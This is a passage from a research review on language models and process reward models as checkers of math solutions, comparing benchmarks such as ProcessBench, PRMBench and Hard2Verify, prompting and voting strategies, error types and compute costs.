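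Many checks ended without a verdict that a program could extract, including more than half of those by the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the rate was 13.3% on OlympiadBench and 18.6% on Omni-MATH. For QwQ-32B-Preview, it was 7.9% and 10.9%. Sometimes a model solved the problem instead of checking the solution and gave its answer in the wrong format. In other cases it ran out of tokens or repeated itself indefinitely.

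In one of these checks, the problem was to find x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/…))). R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed that step 6 of the solution multiplied out a bracket wrongly, which was enough to reject the solution. But it then tried to solve the problem itself. Its algebra gave √2, which is correct because x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/x) simplifies to x² = 2. Its numerical estimate was 2.414, apparently because it started one level down in the fraction, where the value is 1 + 2/√2. It kept trying to reconcile the two numbers and got stuck in a loop.

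A judge can also raise valid doubts about a solution and still accept it. While checking a geometry proof, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B flagged three of the five steps as doubtful, including an unjustified appeal to symmetry. It wrongly accepted the proof anyway because it judged the final answer correct.

Most of this model's accurate checks took fewer than 3,000 tokens. Its inaccurate checks varied more in length, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens. That peak probably reflects an output limit, since Khalifa and colleagues allowed their own trained checkers at most 8,192 tokens. A check that reaches the limit has no verdict and so counts as wrong, however good its reasoning was. After light training on sample checks, the same model usually finished within 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

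### One index or a verdict on every step

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 judges with two prompts on Hard2Verify, their benchmark of olympiad-level solutions by frontier models. The first prompt asked for the index of the first wrong step. The second asked for a yes or no on every step in a single reply, and they took the first "no" as the first wrong step. F1 scores were higher with the second prompt for 12 judges and lower for 11.

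The table shows scores for four of the judges, with the score for the index prompt first in each cell. The accuracies for the step-by-step prompt were calculated from the published F1 scores and averages.

| Judge | F1 | Correct solutions passed (%) | First errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 52.4 → 81.0 | 52.5 → 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 78.6 → 85.7 | 62.7 → 67.7 |
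| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 → 57.8 | 52.4 → 90.5 | 39.9 → 42.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 88.1 → 97.6 | 30.4 → 20.3 |

Pandit and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompt makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model is good enough at judging steps. That may explain GPT-5's improvement, but Gemini located slightly fewer errors with this prompt and improved only by passing more correct solutions. Of the 23 judges, 19 passed more correct solutions with the step-by-step prompt. Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, already passed most of them with the other prompt, so it had little room to improve on correct solutions, and it missed more errors with the step-by-step prompt. The benchmark has only 42 fully correct solutions. Gemini went from passing 22 of them to passing 34 with the step-by-step prompt, and GPT-5's increase from 33 to 36 could easily be chance.

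In the tests by Tyen and colleagues, by contrast, asking GPT-4 about every step made it raise more false alarms, but it judged the steps one at a time. A model that gives all its verdicts in one reply can read the whole solution before it judges any step.

The effect of the prompt also depends on the model. Khalifa and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview did best when asked to look for the first wrong step before answering yes or no. It scored 65.4 on OlympiadBench and 69.0 on Omni-MATH, even though 17–18% of its replies were unusable. When asked to give a verdict on every step in one reply, it scored 40.1 and 36.6, barely above the team's random baselines of 39.1 and 32.7. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also did best with the first prompt, but its scores varied much less between prompts.

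Another option is to make a separate call for each step, showing the judge only the problem and the solution up to that step. ProcessBench solutions average 7.56 steps, so this takes about as many calls as a vote of eight. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares the two methods, and also combines them by taking eight votes on every step:

| Judge | One check | Vote of eight | One call per step | Eight votes per step |
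|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

One call per step beat the vote of eight for every judge, though only by 0.8 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Combining the two methods gave the three larger models almost the same score, which suggests that much of the difference between their single checks came from unreliable output. But the combination takes about 60 calls per solution, and for QwQ-32B it scored only 2.7 points higher than one call per step.

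### Longer thinking or more votes

Some models let the user choose how much they think before answering. Pandit and colleagues tested the effect of this setting on Hard2Verify, scoring the models' verdicts on every step. Moving from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by about 12% in relative terms.

They then tried to match high-effort checking by combining several low-effort checks. They sampled 32 low-effort checks of each solution from gpt-oss-20B, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. This scored hardly any better than a single low-effort check. They attribute this to checking being a sequential task, in which more time on each step helps more than several rushed judgments.

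There is also a statistical reason. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the standard result for independent votes with two options. If each vote is right with probability p above ½, the majority can be made as reliable as desired by adding votes, and the number needed grows as 1/(p − ½)². If p is below ½, the majority is almost always wrong with enough votes. For a judge, p depends on the solution. If a judge notices a subtle error in a proof in 30% of its checks, a majority of nine checks will catch it about 10% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 2% of the time.

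In the ProcessBench tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, wrongly found errors in most correct solutions. When Zheng and colleagues ran it once with greedy decoding, it accepted 10.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions as correct. When they took a vote over eight samples, it accepted only 0.8%.

Votes can also share a cause of failure, such as a false lemma that the model accepts every time. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine voters who usually make independent mistakes but sometimes tend to fail together. In one setting, the shared failure occurs in one case in ten, and each voter is wrong 80% of the time in those cases and 20% of the time otherwise. A single voter is then wrong in 26% of cases, and the majority of nine in about 12%. With unlimited voters, the majority would still be wrong in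 10% of cases.

Voting works much better against random failures. If a fifth of a judge's checks end without a usable answer, and these failures are independent, all eight checks will fail for only about one in 390,000 solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview gained 20 points from voting on ProcessBench. If only 17–18% of its checks ended without a usable answer, those failures can't explain the whole gain, so its verdicts probably also varied a lot from one check to the next. QwQ-32B, the finished version of that model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B each gained only 2.3 points.

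Khalifa and colleagues used their trained checker to choose among solutions, and compared having it think longer with having it check each solution more times at the same token budget. They averaged the scores from repeated checks instead of taking a vote, so one very low score could still affect the result. The two methods performed about equally well, though repeated checking was slightly better in some cases. Eight checks per solution were little better than four.

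### Rejecting a solution after one objection

Several short checks can be more useful if a proof is rejected when any of them reports an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on olympiad proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. The results kept improving as the number of checks grew, while majority voting barely changed them. In the example of the subtle error that a judge notices 30% of the time, at least one of nine checks will report it 96% of the time.

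Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 2% of correct proofs, and one objection is enough to reject a proof, nine independent checks will reject about 17% of correct proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that extra checks can only add objections, so they reduce missed errors but increase false alarms.

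To save computation, Huang and colleagues first check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stop as soon as a round finds an error. With at most seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's F1 for verdicts on whole proofs rose from 78.0 to 84.9. The model rejected 84% of the flawed proofs, up from about 68%, but accepted 86% of the correct ones, down from 92%. This method also used tokens more efficiently than longer thinking in a single check.

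Some apparent false alarms pointed to real errors that the human graders had missed. The team reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the graders had marked as correct. Nine contained critical errors, nine had minor ones, and the other two objections were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless, so the rule is much safer with a strong judge. The judges in these tests didn't have to locate the error. To name the first wrong step, a judge would also need a way to choose between objections to different steps, and always taking the earliest would favour false alarms near the start.

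### Why long checks are often wrong

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's long checks were often wrong, but this does not necessarily contradict the gains from high effort. Khalifa and colleagues compared short and long checks of different solutions, and a hard solution probably both takes longer to check and is more likely to be misjudged. Pandit and colleagues changed the amount of thinking on the same set of solutions, which is better evidence about what extra thinking does.

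Suppose a judge spends 2,000 tokens on each easy solution and gets 90% of them right, and spends 7,000 on each hard one and gets 50% right. If more thinking raised these figures to 95% and 60%, the longer checks would still be wrong more often. The output limit widens this gap because unfinished checks count as errors. The high-effort models on Hard2Verify could use up to 32,000 tokens, so they had more room to finish.

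Extra thinking doesn't help indefinitely. On 200 Omni-MATH cases from ProcessBench, Khalifa and colleagues made an untuned judge model recheck its work with prompts such as "Did I miss something?" Its score fell beyond 16,000 tokens. Forcing a model to continue after it has reached a verdict may give it more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. A high-effort setting that the developer trained into the model may not have the same effect.

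### What a verdict costs

A single check of 3,000 tokens takes fairly little compute, but a vote of eight such checks takes 24,000 tokens, and eight votes on every step would take about 180,000 if each call were that long. Huang and colleagues report that recent DeepSeek systems check each candidate proof 64 times, so solving one olympiad problem can take thousands of calls.

They also measured how many tokens Gemini 3 Pro used on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, counting input tokens at a lower rate to reflect their price. Without checking, the model scored 13 points out of 42 and used 129,000 tokens. When it revised its proofs in response to 12 parallel checks per round, it scored 17 and used 1.31 million. With checks of progressively smaller parts, it scored 22 and used 985,000. These totals include the tokens used to write and revise the proofs. Six problems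 are too few to show precisely how much each method helps.

Using more compute to check solutions can be worthwhile even if it leaves less for generating them. In the best-of-N tests in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose among eight solutions by combining its verdicts on the steps and on the whole solution, and was right 52.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was right 50.6% of the time when choosing among 64 solutions, with roughly similar total compute.

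## Kinds of mathematical error and which ones are missed

ProcessBench scores treat all errors alike, from a slip in multiplication to a missing case in a proof. The criteria that Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators correspond to four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as 7 × 8 = 54;
- logical errors, such as "every multiple of 4 is even, so the even number n is a multiple of 4";
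- conceptual errors, such as treating 1 as a prime number;
- completeness errors, such as dividing x² = 3x by x without considering x = 0.

The annotators didn't record which kind each error was, because sorting the errors proved intractable. For example, step 2 of the cosine solution relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). This misapplies a formula, which makes it a mathematical error. But the solver may have confused cosine with sine, for which the identity is true, and that would make it a conceptual error. The evidence on which kinds of error checkers miss therefore comes from datasets with other classifications.

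### Errors in word problems and olympiad solutions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, avoided the sorting problem by choosing the type of error first, then having GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that one step contained one error of that type. For each of nine types, they made 100 flawed solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to problems from MathQA, another collection of word problems. Three evaluators checked 180 of the 1,800 solutions and found that 92.5% met the requirements.

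The table gives an example of each type of error. It also shows how often, on average, six models identified the step containing the error, and how often GPT-4 noticed that the solution contained one. None of the six was a reasoning model.

| Type | Example | Step located, six-model average (%) | Error noticed by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 × 15 = 170 | 20.3 | 68.1 |
| Missing step | Giving the price of one ticket as the price of four | 32.0 | 93.5 |
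| Counting | Counting Monday to Friday as four days | 32.3 | 95.5 |
| Unit conversion | 2 hours = 100 minutes | 32.3 | 98.8 |
| Formula confusion | Using the perimeter formula to find an area | 34.3 | 99.5 |
| Context value | Using 21 apples when the problem gives 12 | 36.2 | 98.6 |
| Contradictory step | Finding 18, then using 16 in the next step | 36.7 | 93.4 |
| Operator | Adding price and quantity instead of multiplying | 38.3 | 98.8 |
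| Hallucination | Applying a discount that the problem never mentions | 40.8 | 96.8 |

Calculation errors were the hardest to locate, and GPT-4 overlooked about a third of them. All 1,800 solutions contain an error, so the table doesn't measure false alarms.

Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-MATH*, classified errors that models had made naturally on olympiad problems. They gave GPT-4o each model's solution along with the reference solution and had it judge every step. It sorted the wrong steps into five types:

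- logical errors, such as the false inference about multiples of 4;
- calculation errors, such as 7 × 8 = 54;
- accumulation, where a step is wrong because of an earlier one, as in step 3 of the cosine solution;
- unrelated steps, such as remarking that 568 is even;
- other errors.

For the strongest models, logical errors were the most common, followed by accumulation and then calculation errors. A first error can't be an accumulation error, so such errors matter only to a checker that must judge every step. The accuracy of the labels also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. It scored 53.5 on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, although it had no reference solutions there.

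In *Right Is Not Enough*, mathematics graduate students classified the errors in olympiad-type solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of the flawed solutions, 59.8% had a logical fallacy as their main error, and 34.1% reached their conclusion by guessing. An example of guessing would be testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that n² + n + 41 is always prime, when it is not prime at n = 40. The other three types, together about 6%, were calculation errors, circular reasoning (such as assuming the inequality to be proved), and mishandled inequalities (such as multiplying a < b by −1 without reversing the sign). Calculation errors, the kind GPT-4 overlooked in word problems, are therefore a small part of what a checker has to find in these solutions.

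### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, tested 25 models on 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o alter them, with a separate prompt for each class of error. The classes form three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular logic. One redundant step repeats the division 1.50/1200 = 0.00125 to confirm it. In a circular solution, the task is to find x³ − 2x + 1 given that x² − x − 1 = 0, and the solver assumes that the answer is 2 and then verifies it.
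- Soundness covers false statements (91 is prime), contradictions (finding x = 4 and later using x = 5), rules borrowed from another domain (the sine identity applied to cosine), and false statements made with great confidence ("2⁵ is, without any doubt, 30").
- Sensitivity covers missing prerequisites (dividing by x when x could be 0) and deceptive statements that are nearly right (√(x²) = x for every real x). This group also includes 165 correct solutions by QwQ, which test whether a checker accepts different routes to the same answer.

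Each of the eight error classes has about 750 solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the dataset. They judged that more than 92% of the alterations were reasonable errors of the intended class and that more than 98% differed from the original.

The benchmark's score, called PRMScore, combines two ordinary F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong steps:

PRMScore = w₁ · F1_wrong + w₂ · F1_correct

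The published results are consistent with a score that weights wrong and correct steps equally. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, an early Google reasoning model, got 47.8 on wrong steps and 89.7 on correct ones, which average to its score of 68.8. Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50, but because only about 16% of the steps are wrong, flipping a coin for each step would score about 43 and marking every step correct would score about 46.

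Gemini scored 68.8, the best result on the full benchmark. o1-mini also scored 68.8, but on a sample of 394 solutions, which the team used to save money. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 on 50 solutions from each of the nine classes. Each volunteer judged three classes, so the human score for each class comes from one person.

The next table shows the percentage of wrong steps that six of the models flagged in each class.

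| Class | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 41.5 | 53.3 | 47.1 | 31.4 | 70.4 | 5.4 |
| Circular logic | 46.6 | 57.3 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 66.2 | 22.8 |
| False statement | 69.8 | 69.0 | 55.5 | 38.1 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Contradiction | 68.6 | 65.7 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 74.3 | 54.5 |
| Wrong domain | 77.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 57.0 | 80.4 | 58.7 |
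| Confident error | 72.7 | 78.1 | 55.8 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Missing prerequisite | 33.1 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 21.5 | 34.7 | 24.1 |
| Deceptive statement | 48.2 | 54.1 | 37.0 | 26.6 | 39.3 | 44.3 |
| Correct steps passed, all classes | 86.9 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 82.9 | 93.8 |
| PRMScore | 68.8 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

All four reasoning judges in the table, as well as GPT-4o, overlooked missing prerequisites more often than any other kind of error. People scored 81.6 on this class and the best model about 63, the widest gap of any class. A likely reason is that an omission leaves no false statement to test. A checker can expose a false identity by trying a number in it, but to notice a missing case, it has to work out what the argument needs. Similarly, judges accept unjustified claims in olympiad proofs.

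The PRM missed redundant steps most often, flagging only 5.4% of them. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a redundant step is true and a PRM that learned to recognise errors should pass it. The MR-GSM8K annotators also accepted such steps. PRMBench marks the repeated division in the currency problem as wrong, although rechecking a calculation is often good practice. Someone who only wants to find errors can ignore this class.

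The classes are harder to compare because their errors occur at different positions in the solutions. Song and colleagues found that PRMs did better on errors that came later in a solution, while proprietary language models did about equally well at every position. The first wrong step is on average step 11.4 for confident errors, 6.2 for missing prerequisites and 4.9 for circular logic. The PRM's good result on confident errors may therefore be partly due to GPT-4o having put them later.

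The reasoning models' advantage also nearly disappears on PRMBench. o1-mini led GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench but leads by only 2 here, and QwQ-32B-Preview scores below GPT-4o. This may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the errors and so recognises them more easily. PRMBench also scores every wrong step, not only the first.

DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was the newest reasoning judge in the comparison, so these results describe early reasoning models and not the frontier models of late 2026. For o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the sample had only about 48 solutions per class, so small differences between their figures mean little. (The results for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM are unclear, because the paper gives it a PRMScore of 65.1 in one place and 36.2 in another.)

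### What planted errors can show

When researchers instruct a model to plant an error, they know its type and roughly where it is without having to classify it afterwards. They can also make as many examples of a rare error as of a common one. This makes planted errors useful for comparing how well one checker handles different types of error, as in the result on missing prerequisites.

The labels can still be wrong about the exact step. In one PRMBench problem, the task is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), which equals 1/8. The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines, and the label puts the first error at step 8, where the detour begins. The formula is unhelpful but true, and the first false statement comes in step 12, which replaces sin(π/4) with 1. A checker that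 looked for false statements would choose step 12 and lose credit for not flagging the earlier steps.

The last step of the altered solution also shows that the error was planted. It includes the remark "the mistake didn't change the value of x", which a solver unaware of the mistake would not write. Even without such a remark, a planted error may be less consistent with the steps around it than a natural error would be, because those steps come from a solution that was originally correct. A solver who misreads a problem, by contrast, usually carries the misreading through to the end. Other planted changes aren't errors at all, including some that GPT-4 made for the MR-GSM8K team's training data.

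Planted errors also don't show how often a checker will fail in practice, because the mix of error types is artificial. PRMBench gives its eight error classes almost equal weight and has no class for guessing, which was the main error in a third of the flawed solutions in *Right Is Not Enough*. A checker could improve its PRMScore considerably by learning to flag redundant steps without getting any better at judging olympiad solutions.

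### Whether naming the type helps to locate the error

Predicting the type of an error seems to help a checker locate it slightly, but is harder than locating it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 identified the wrong step in 84.3% of the GSM8K solutions but the correct error type in only 51.6%. The six models classified missing steps correctly 2.9% of the time. GPT-3.5 labelled many kinds of error as calculation errors, including more of the contradictory steps than it classified correctly. Type labels from such models would explain errors poorly, even when the models located the errors correctly.

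Li and colleagues also tried prompts that supplied the error types. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy at locating the wrong step doubled from 14.7% to 29.4%, while GPT-4's rose only from 84.3% to 87.8%. If a prompt names the type of error that GPT-4 planted, the model gets a hint it wouldn't have in ordinary use, so the gains may overstate the benefit of thinking about error types.

A general list of error types doesn't have this problem. In *Right Is Not Enough*, adding such a list to the prompt raised the F1 of all four judges tested, for example from 52.9 to 66.7 for QwQ-32B and from 60.8 to 65.2 for o1-mini. But these scores measure whether a judge rejects flawed solutions, not whether it finds the wrong step. Most of the solutions are flawed, so rejecting every one would give an F1 of about 75 on the 146 problems with a definite answer. The list may have raised the scores only by making the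 judges more likely to reject solutions.

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*. They trained PathFinder-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter PRM that classifies errors before it scores a step. It distinguishes math errors, such as bad algebra or a misapplied formula, from consistency errors, where a step conflicts with the problem or with earlier steps. The false cosine identity is a math error. Searching for n between 0 and 360 when the problem specifies 0 to 180 would be a consistency error.

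PathFinder-PRM processes each step twice. It first predicts whether the step has a math error and whether it has a consistency error, making both predictions at once so that neither influences the other. It then adds these predictions to the input and estimates the probability that the step is correct and useful, which it uses as the step's score.

About 345,000 of the 400,000 training solutions came from PRM800K. Its human labels show which steps are wrong but not why, so Pala and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B judge the type of each error. They discarded cases where the model found nothing wrong with a step that people had marked as wrong.

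The team then retrained the PRM without parts of the method. In the table, guided search means building a solution step by step, with the PRM choosing each step from eight candidates. The guided search score is the average percentage of problems solved across six test sets.

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then a score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
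| One general error label, then a score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Score only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

Separating the two error types added 2.5 points on ProcessBench, which tests error location. The intermediate prediction alone didn't help there, since the version with one general error label did slightly worse than the version that only gave a score. Trained only on PRM800K, the full method scored 65.2 on ProcessBench and the score-only version scored 64.9. Gains this small could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

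On PRMBench, separating the types raised the overall score by only 0.4 points and lowered the average for the soundness classes from 71.5 to 70.8. The gain in guided search is also less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, on which the full version solved six more problems in total.

PathFinder-PRM scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench, 67.7 against 65.5, with less than a third as much training data. Most of that lead came from the redundancy and circular logic categories, and the two models scored almost the same on soundness (70.8 and 71.0). On ProcessBench, where only the location of the first error counts, the Qwen model scored higher, 73.5 against 69.5.

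## From grade-school problems to olympiad proofs

Errors in olympiad solutions are more often in the argument than in the arithmetic, and they are harder for checkers to locate. The table shows how far the ProcessBench F1 of five checkers fell from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues tested o1-mini, QwQ-32B-Preview and the Skywork model. The scores for QwQ-32B come from Feng and colleagues, and those for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from Zhang and colleagues.

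| Checker | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 10.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning judge | 90.2 | 77.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 16.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning judge | 88.0 | 61.3 | 26.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 49.8 |

The Skywork PRM was 22 points behind o1-mini on GSM8K and 61 points behind on Omni-MATH, so a test on grade-school problems alone would have missed most of the gap. How far a checker's score falls on harder problems doesn't depend only on its type. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a PRM, lost fewer points than QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model.

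### Missed errors and false alarms

The next table separates missed errors from false alarms. It adds Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and Qwen3-8B, which can check a solution with or without a long chain of thought. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-8B without the long chain of thought. Each cell gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which the checker found the first error, then the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

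| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 61.4 / 54.6 | 55.7 / 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 / 96.4 | 58.4 / 83.0 | 54.0 / 76.1 | 53.8 / 73.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 / 96.9 | 43.3 / 94.6 | 31.0 / 94.1 | 28.2 / 90.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 / 82.9 | 43.8 / 69.2 | 17.9 / 31.9 | 14.0 / 41.9 |

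o1-mini did worse on harder problems mainly because it located fewer errors. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the share of errors it located fell by 14 points, while the share of correct solutions it passed fell by only 6. Llama's share of errors located fell by 44 points, yet it still passed nine in ten correct solutions. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, located between 54% and 58% of the errors on every set, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 96% to 73%.

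QwQ-32B-Preview got worse both at finding errors and at recognizing correct solutions as the problems became harder. On OlympiadBench it accepted only 54.6% of the 339 correct solutions and wrongly rejected about 154. If a developer used o1-mini to filter training data, more flawed solutions would get through on harder problems. The same would happen with QwQ-32B-Preview, which would also discard nearly half of the correct olympiad solutions.

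### What else changes with difficulty

Solutions get longer as problems get harder. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al.) reports averages of 264 tokens on GSM8K, 510 on MATH and about 760 on the two olympiad sets. More steps give a checker more chances to raise a false alarm, but this explains little of QwQ-32B-Preview's trouble on OlympiadBench. The model passed 95.3% of the correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If its risk of a false alarm per step had stayed the same, it would have passed about 92% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. The individual steps must also have been harder for it to judge.

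Stronger models wrote more of the solutions to the harder problems. Two models with only 1.5 billion parameters wrote 83 of the 400 GSM8K solutions and none of the olympiad ones. Models with at least 70 billion parameters wrote about a third of the GSM8K solutions and nearly half of the Omni-MATH ones. A stronger model probably makes fewer crude mistakes, so the errors in its solutions are harder to spot.

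The labels are also less certain on the harder sets. The annotators' votes, converted to a rough F1 score, give about 94 on GSM8K and 88 on Omni-MATH. This score drops 6 points while o1-mini's drops 11, so disputed labels could account for around half of o1-mini's drop. They can't account for much of the Skywork PRM's 50-point drop.

### Hard2Verify

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025, uses 80 problems that ten competitions released in 2024 and 2025. Almost half come from IMO shortlists, and some of the others are from the Putnam, a North American university competition. Without web search or a code interpreter, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem and divided it into steps. The team dropped unsuitable responses, such as those with a few very long steps, and kept 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps.

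The grading took more than 500 hours. The team used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took four hours. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models.

The standard for a correct step is strict. A step that cites a theorem passes only if all of the theorem's conditions hold, and a step that handles a case "by a similar argument" passes only if the argument works for that case. A step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong even if its own logic is valid, though this rule doesn't affect the first-error score.

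Omitted cases are awkward to label because there is no text to mark as wrong. If a proof as a whole leaves out a case, the annotators mark the proof's last step. A checker that marked the earlier step where the proof divides into cases would lose credit, even though it had found the same gap.

By this standard, 1,080 of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong step. The next table gives results for finding the first error.

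| Checker | First errors located (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 49.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 73.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3 | 76.2 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.0 | 55.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.8 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 had scored 83.5 on ProcessBench and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3, so each lost about 40 points. DeepSeek-R1's lead over the PRM grew only from 5 points to 8. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it found only 2 of the 158 first errors.

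Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, scored 10 points below the PRM, but this is weak evidence that the PRM is the better checker. Qwen3-32B also scored below the smaller Qwen3-14B (37.3) and Qwen3-8B (34.3), which suggests that something other than its ability lowered its score. The PRM's percentages correspond to 10 of 18 correct solutions and 23 of 82 flawed ones, 100 in total, so its score seems to come from only half the benchmark. Pandit and colleagues tuned the PRMs' thresholds on 100 of the solutions. If they tested the PRM on the same 100, its score is too high.

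Choosing a step at random would score about 10, not the 50 that Pandit and colleagues assume. Qwen3-32B still did better than chance, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did not, and neither did Skywork-PRM-7B, which scored 8.4.

### The gaps that weak checkers accept

Pandit and colleagues also had the models judge every step. Strong and weak models recognised correct steps about equally well, but they differed greatly in how many wrong steps they caught. GPT-5 passed 94.4% of the correct steps and flagged 78.7% of the wrong ones, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed 98.4% and flagged only 10.1%. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, flagged 14.1% of the wrong steps.

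The models' ranking roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some of that ability to check solutions. Not every weak checker was lenient. When asked only for the first error, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 10.1% of the errors but accepted only 42.9% of the correct solutions.

A proof by Claude Sonnet 4 contains a typical gap. The problem, from the 2024 IMO shortlist, asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Write α = m + β, where m is an integer and 0 ≤ β < 1. The conditions for n = 2 and n = 3 leave two possibilities:

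- m is odd and β is at least 2/3;
- m is even and β is less than 1/3.

The proof has to rule out every α except the even integers, where β = 0. Claude Sonnet 4 asserted that any other α must have an odd m and dealt only with that case, so its proof never excludes a number such as 2.1. For α = 2.1, the condition holds for n = 1 through 9 and first fails at n = 10, where the sum is 111.

Seed-OSS-36B judged this step correct. The annotators marked it wrong because of the missing case and because the proof didn't properly justify its use of a theorem about how the multiples of an irrational number spread out.

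Seed-OSS-36B accepted a similar gap in a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point, then treated them as identical and matched their coefficients. For example, x and x² are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials. To find an error like this, a checker has to identify what the argument needed to prove, as well as check the written calculations.

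### Whether checking is easier than solving

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On almost every problem, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly, and the researchers concluded that checking tends to be easier than solving. If so, a checker might not have to be as capable as the model it supervises.

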